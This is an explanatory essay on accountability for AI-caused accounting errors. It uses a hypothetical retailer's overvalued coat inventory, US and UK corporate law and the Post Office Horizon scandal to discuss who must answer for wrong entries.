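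One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and design, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish points out that the people who had designed the control room, or had put off repairs to save money, received far less attention than the operators, though she doesn't deny that the operators made things worse.

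Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

The retailer's accountant could easily end up in the same position. The system's log records that she approved the coats, but not who decided to give her 19 seconds per product or to leave January's sales off her screen. Before the company blames her, it should establish what she could see, how long she had and whether she could have entered another price.

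### Answering without being to blame

Baum and colleagues offer a way to avoid both leaving no one responsible and blaming someone unfairly: they separate answerability from blame. A person is answerable if others may demand her reasons, but she is open to blame only if those reasons are inadequate. She might justify the outcome by showing that the valuation was sound on the evidence, or excuse it by showing that she couldn't reasonably have known the price was wrong. She might also show that the matter lay outside her role or that her agent didn't cause the harm. If none of this is true, she can at least admit the mistake.

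This duty to answer doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that these people had an earlier opportunity, when they decided what the agent could do, when it had to stop and how they would inspect its work. A chief accountant whose agent prepares 50,000 entries a month can't foresee which one will be wrong. But before the agent started, she could have required it to compare every valuation with recent sales.

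Those affected also have a right to an answer when nobody can reconstruct how the model reached its result. The retailer may be right that the model is too complicated, but the bank can then ask why the retailer used it to value the collateral. Baum and colleagues would postpone using a system that people can't oversee properly.

They also argue that giving one person more responsibility need not leave the others with less. The retailer and the provider can each owe a full explanation. Dividing responsibility can also discourage people from preventing errors. Suppose five people would each bear a fifth of the 100,000-dollar loss, and a specialist's 15,000-dollar test has an even chance of preventing it. The test is worth 50,000 dollars to the company but only 10,000 to each of the five, so none of them would pay for it.

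This account establishes who has to explain a wrong entry, but not who has to pay for it. It also excludes deployments with several principals (people on whose behalf an AI agent acts) or several agents. A forecast that serves both the coat department and the finance department is close to such a case. Baum and colleagues also warn of oversight theatre, in which a company fakes oversight by keeping documents and inspection records that nobody really uses.

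### What American law demands

Whether anyone controlled the figure matters less in law. If the retailer's shares are listed in New York, most of its duties come from the Securities Exchange Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| Rule | Who answers | For what | Does it depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books-and-records rules | The company | Records that reflect its transactions and assets accurately and in reasonable detail, and adequate accounting controls | The SEC need not prove intent |
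| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | Signed statements about each periodic report and the controls behind it | Partly: the statements about accuracy are "based on" their knowledge |
| Section 404 | Management, and the auditor at larger companies | A yearly assessment of the controls over financial reporting | No |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | A separate certification with criminal penalties | Yes: they must know that the report falls short |
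| Recovery of pay | Executive officers | Bonuses calculated from figures that the company later restates | No |

Under section 302, a finance chief who believed the 75-dollar figure can truthfully say that he knew of no false statement. But he also states that he is responsible for the controls and has evaluated them, which is much harder to defend if nobody ever looked at how the forecast enters the stock valuation. Section 906 applies only if he knew the figure was wrong. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of 1 million dollars, or twenty years and 5 million dollars if he acted wilfully.

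Section 404 applies to the controls even when the figures are right. A company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. If the retailer has no check on products with a write-down of zero, it may have to report a material weakness even in a year when coat prices happened to hold up and the forecast proved right.

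A wrong forecast also does not always make the entry an error. American and international accounting rules both distinguish errors from changes in estimates. Under the international rules, a company makes an error if it fails to use reliable information that was available when it approved the accounts and that it could reasonably have obtained. By mid-January the retailer's own records showed sales of 400 coats a week, so a valuation at 75 dollars that it approved in February is an error. If coats had sold well until a rival's unexpected collapse in March, the retailer would record the loss in the new year and leave the old accounts unchanged. Monitoring can therefore weaken a company's position as well as strengthen it. A dashboard that showed the poor sales is evidence that the information was available, and someone will ask why nobody acted on it.

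If the error is material, the company has to correct the published accounts. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, listed companies must then recover the excess incentive pay that executive officers received over the previous three financial years, even if the officers did nothing wrong. The company may not insure them against this loss, and it can drop the claim only in narrow circumstances, for instance if recovery would cost more than it brings in.

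The amount a finance chief must repay depends on the bonus formula. Suppose the retailer reported a profit before tax of 2,050,000 dollars, and the correct figure is 1,950,000. A finance chief who received 2% of profit owes 2,000 dollars. One who received a fixed 50,000 dollars for reaching 2 million owes all of it. The error is about 5% of profit, which many accountants use as a rough threshold for materiality. SEC staff have warned against relying on such a percentage alone. They say a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it raises managers' pay.

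The rule gives executives a financial reason to care about the forecast, but it may also give them a reason to argue that an error is too small to correct.

### Directors and senior managers

If the retailer is incorporated in Delaware, as many American companies are, its directors also have a duty of oversight, which goes back to the 1996 Caremark case. To hold them liable, shareholders must show bad faith, for example that the directors never tried to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In 2023 a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that officers have this duty too, generally within their own area. A finance chief who kept ignoring alerts about inventory valuations would be more exposed to liability than one whose alerts were poor.

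Delaware courts have treated business risks more leniently than breaches of law. In 2009 a judge dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses from subprime mortgages, because the directors had no duty to predict the market correctly. So directors are unlikely to be liable for a coat price that was simply too high. But in 2020 a judge let a case over financial reporting proceed against directors of Kandi Technologies, a vehicle maker that had restated three years of accounts. According to the complaint, its audit committee met rarely and briefly, although the company had already reported weaknesses in its controls. At that stage, the judge had to accept reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour.

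Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on carefully chosen experts. An AI system is not an officer, employee or expert in this sense, though its output may well count as a company record. A cautious board would have an employee present and defend an AI forecast, so that the directors rely on someone they can question.

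British law has no close equivalent of section 302 for listed companies in general, but the UK Corporate Governance Code now expects the board to declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the financial year. The board should also describe any that were not and what it is doing about them. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so most of the first declarations will appear in 2027. Boards decide which controls are material, and a company may depart from the code if it explains why. A board could leave the coat forecast off its list, but it would have to explain that choice after a large misstatement.

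The rules for banks and insurers place more responsibility on individuals. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, 81,620 pounds. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them then couldn't use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that a manager can be penalised for relying on a supplier without enough assurance.

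It's less clear what reasonable steps would be for an AI agent. TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee called in January for clearer guidance on senior managers' responsibilities. The article, written by an employee of UiPath, which sells automation software, points out that compliance staff may know the policy, technologists the model and operations staff the customer's experience, while an agent can act across all these areas in seconds. A senior manager may remain responsible for the result without having the evidence to explain it.

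### No known case yet

No public enforcement case or restatement from 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute a wrong accounting entry to an AI system. The American cases that mention AI mostly concern false claims about it. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation over misleading statements about its AI for taking drive-through orders. In April 2025 the SEC and prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with deceiving investors about how much of the work AI did. Two Sigma's settlement did concern faulty models, but the firm used them for investing rather than accounting.

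AI may still have made serious errors in accounts. When a company restates its figures, it usually names the account and the weak control, and may have no reason to mention the software. Some executives in Workiva's survey knew of AI errors that had reached the board or outsiders. Until a court or regulator decides a case involving such an error, nobody knows how much checking of an AI forecast counts as reasonable.

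### Six people and 100,000 dollars

Suppose the retailer published its accounts in February without the write-down, and someone discovers the mistake in March. Each person involved faces a different question.

| Who | Question | Monitoring that would help them answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who runs the forecast | Did you know that it had never seen a price below 70 dollars? | Test results and a dated warning to the finance department |
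| Vendor | Did you disclose the model's limits and changes? | A history of versions, known limitations and notices to customers |
| Controller, who heads the accounting department | Why did you accept a write-down of zero? | A comparison with January's sales and rivals' prices, with reasons |
| Finance chief | Why did you certify the controls? | An evaluation that covered forecasts used in valuations |
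| Audit committee | What did you ask about this estimate? | Minutes that record questions, answers and follow-up |
| External auditor | Why did you accept the figure? | An independent estimate, or a test against later sales |

If the analyst warned the controller in November and has the e-mail, she has a good defense. The controller then has to explain ignoring the warning. The finance chief's position depends on whether the company had a procedure for passing such warnings on. Audit committees of American listed companies must give employees a confidential way to raise accounting concerns, so the analyst could also have written to the committee. The committee would then have to show that somebody read her message.

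Perhaps the vendor changed the model on 20 December without telling anyone, and the forecast jumped from 58 dollars to 75. The vendor has to explain the change, but that doesn't excuse the controller, since a comparison with January's sales would have revealed the wrong price whatever its cause.

Individual accountants have duties of their own. Since December 2024, the international code of ethics for accountants has required them to consider whether a technology's output is suitable for the purpose before they use it. A controller who belongs to a professional body that follows the code could face questions from that body as well as from her employer.

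If the finance chief saw the January sales and told the controller to wait until after the bonuses, he knew the accounts were wrong. The forecast then hardly matters, and the criminal provisions may apply. An investigator could only find this out from messages and the record of who opened which report. The same records protect him if he never saw the figures, although he would then have to explain why nobody showed them to him.

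The auditor's duty is separate. Auditors don't prepare the accounts and give only reasonable assurance, so a wrong figure doesn't prove that they failed. They can test an estimate by examining how the company made it, by making their own or by looking at what happened afterwards. January sales figures were available, so the third method would have taken little effort. An auditor who skipped all three has little defence. But if the auditor had set the threshold for material errors at 500,000 dollars, leaving the coats out of the sample may have been reasonable, though that doesn't excuse the controller.

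Lehner and colleagues note that auditing standards now often hold auditors liable when a system's decisions cause an audit failure. An audit firm that used its own AI to approve the 75 dollars would therefore have to explain two systems.

### The Post Office's ledger

The British Post Office shows what can happen when an organisation presumes that its ledger is right. Horizon, the accounting system it introduced from 1999, used no AI and came from the company that became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, recorded their sales and cash in it. When Horizon showed more money than they had in the till, the Post Office demanded that they pay the difference.

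Some of the shortfalls came from faults in the software. In 2015, a branch in Dalmellington in Scotland received 8,000 pounds in cash. The screen didn't respond properly when the user confirmed the delivery, and each further press of the key recorded the delivery again. Horizon showed 32,000 pounds, so the branch appeared to be 24,000 short. An agent that gets no confirmation and posts a write-down twice makes much the same mistake.

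The retailer's accountant can reverse a duplicate entry, but subpostmasters often couldn't. They had limited access to the transaction data, and at the end of an accounting period they couldn't record in Horizon that they disputed a figure. They had to pay, or accept the debt, before they could start the next period. Some entered false cash figures so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting.

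Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence and didn't disclose enough of it. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Others lost their businesses, homes or savings. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

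In 2019, in a case brought by a group of subpostmasters, a High Court judge found that the Post Office's Horizon software had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

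The subpostmasters were a crumple zone in Elish's sense because they took nearly all of the blame for a system they had little control over. Their case also shows why a duty to answer regardless of fault needs limits. The Post Office in effect imposed such a duty on people who could not inspect or change the software. Baum and colleagues justify the duty on the grounds that whoever bears it had an earlier chance to take precautions, but with Horizon it was the Post Office and Fujitsu that had that chance.

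A similar injustice could happen in the retailer's warehouse. Suppose an agent records a delivery of 200 coats twice, at 60 dollars each. The books show 12,000 dollars' worth of coats that never existed, and the clerk who counts the stock finds 200 fewer than the books show. If the retailer presumes the ledger is right, she looks like a thief. The supplier's delivery note would show that only 200 coats arrived, so the retailer should check it before accusing her.
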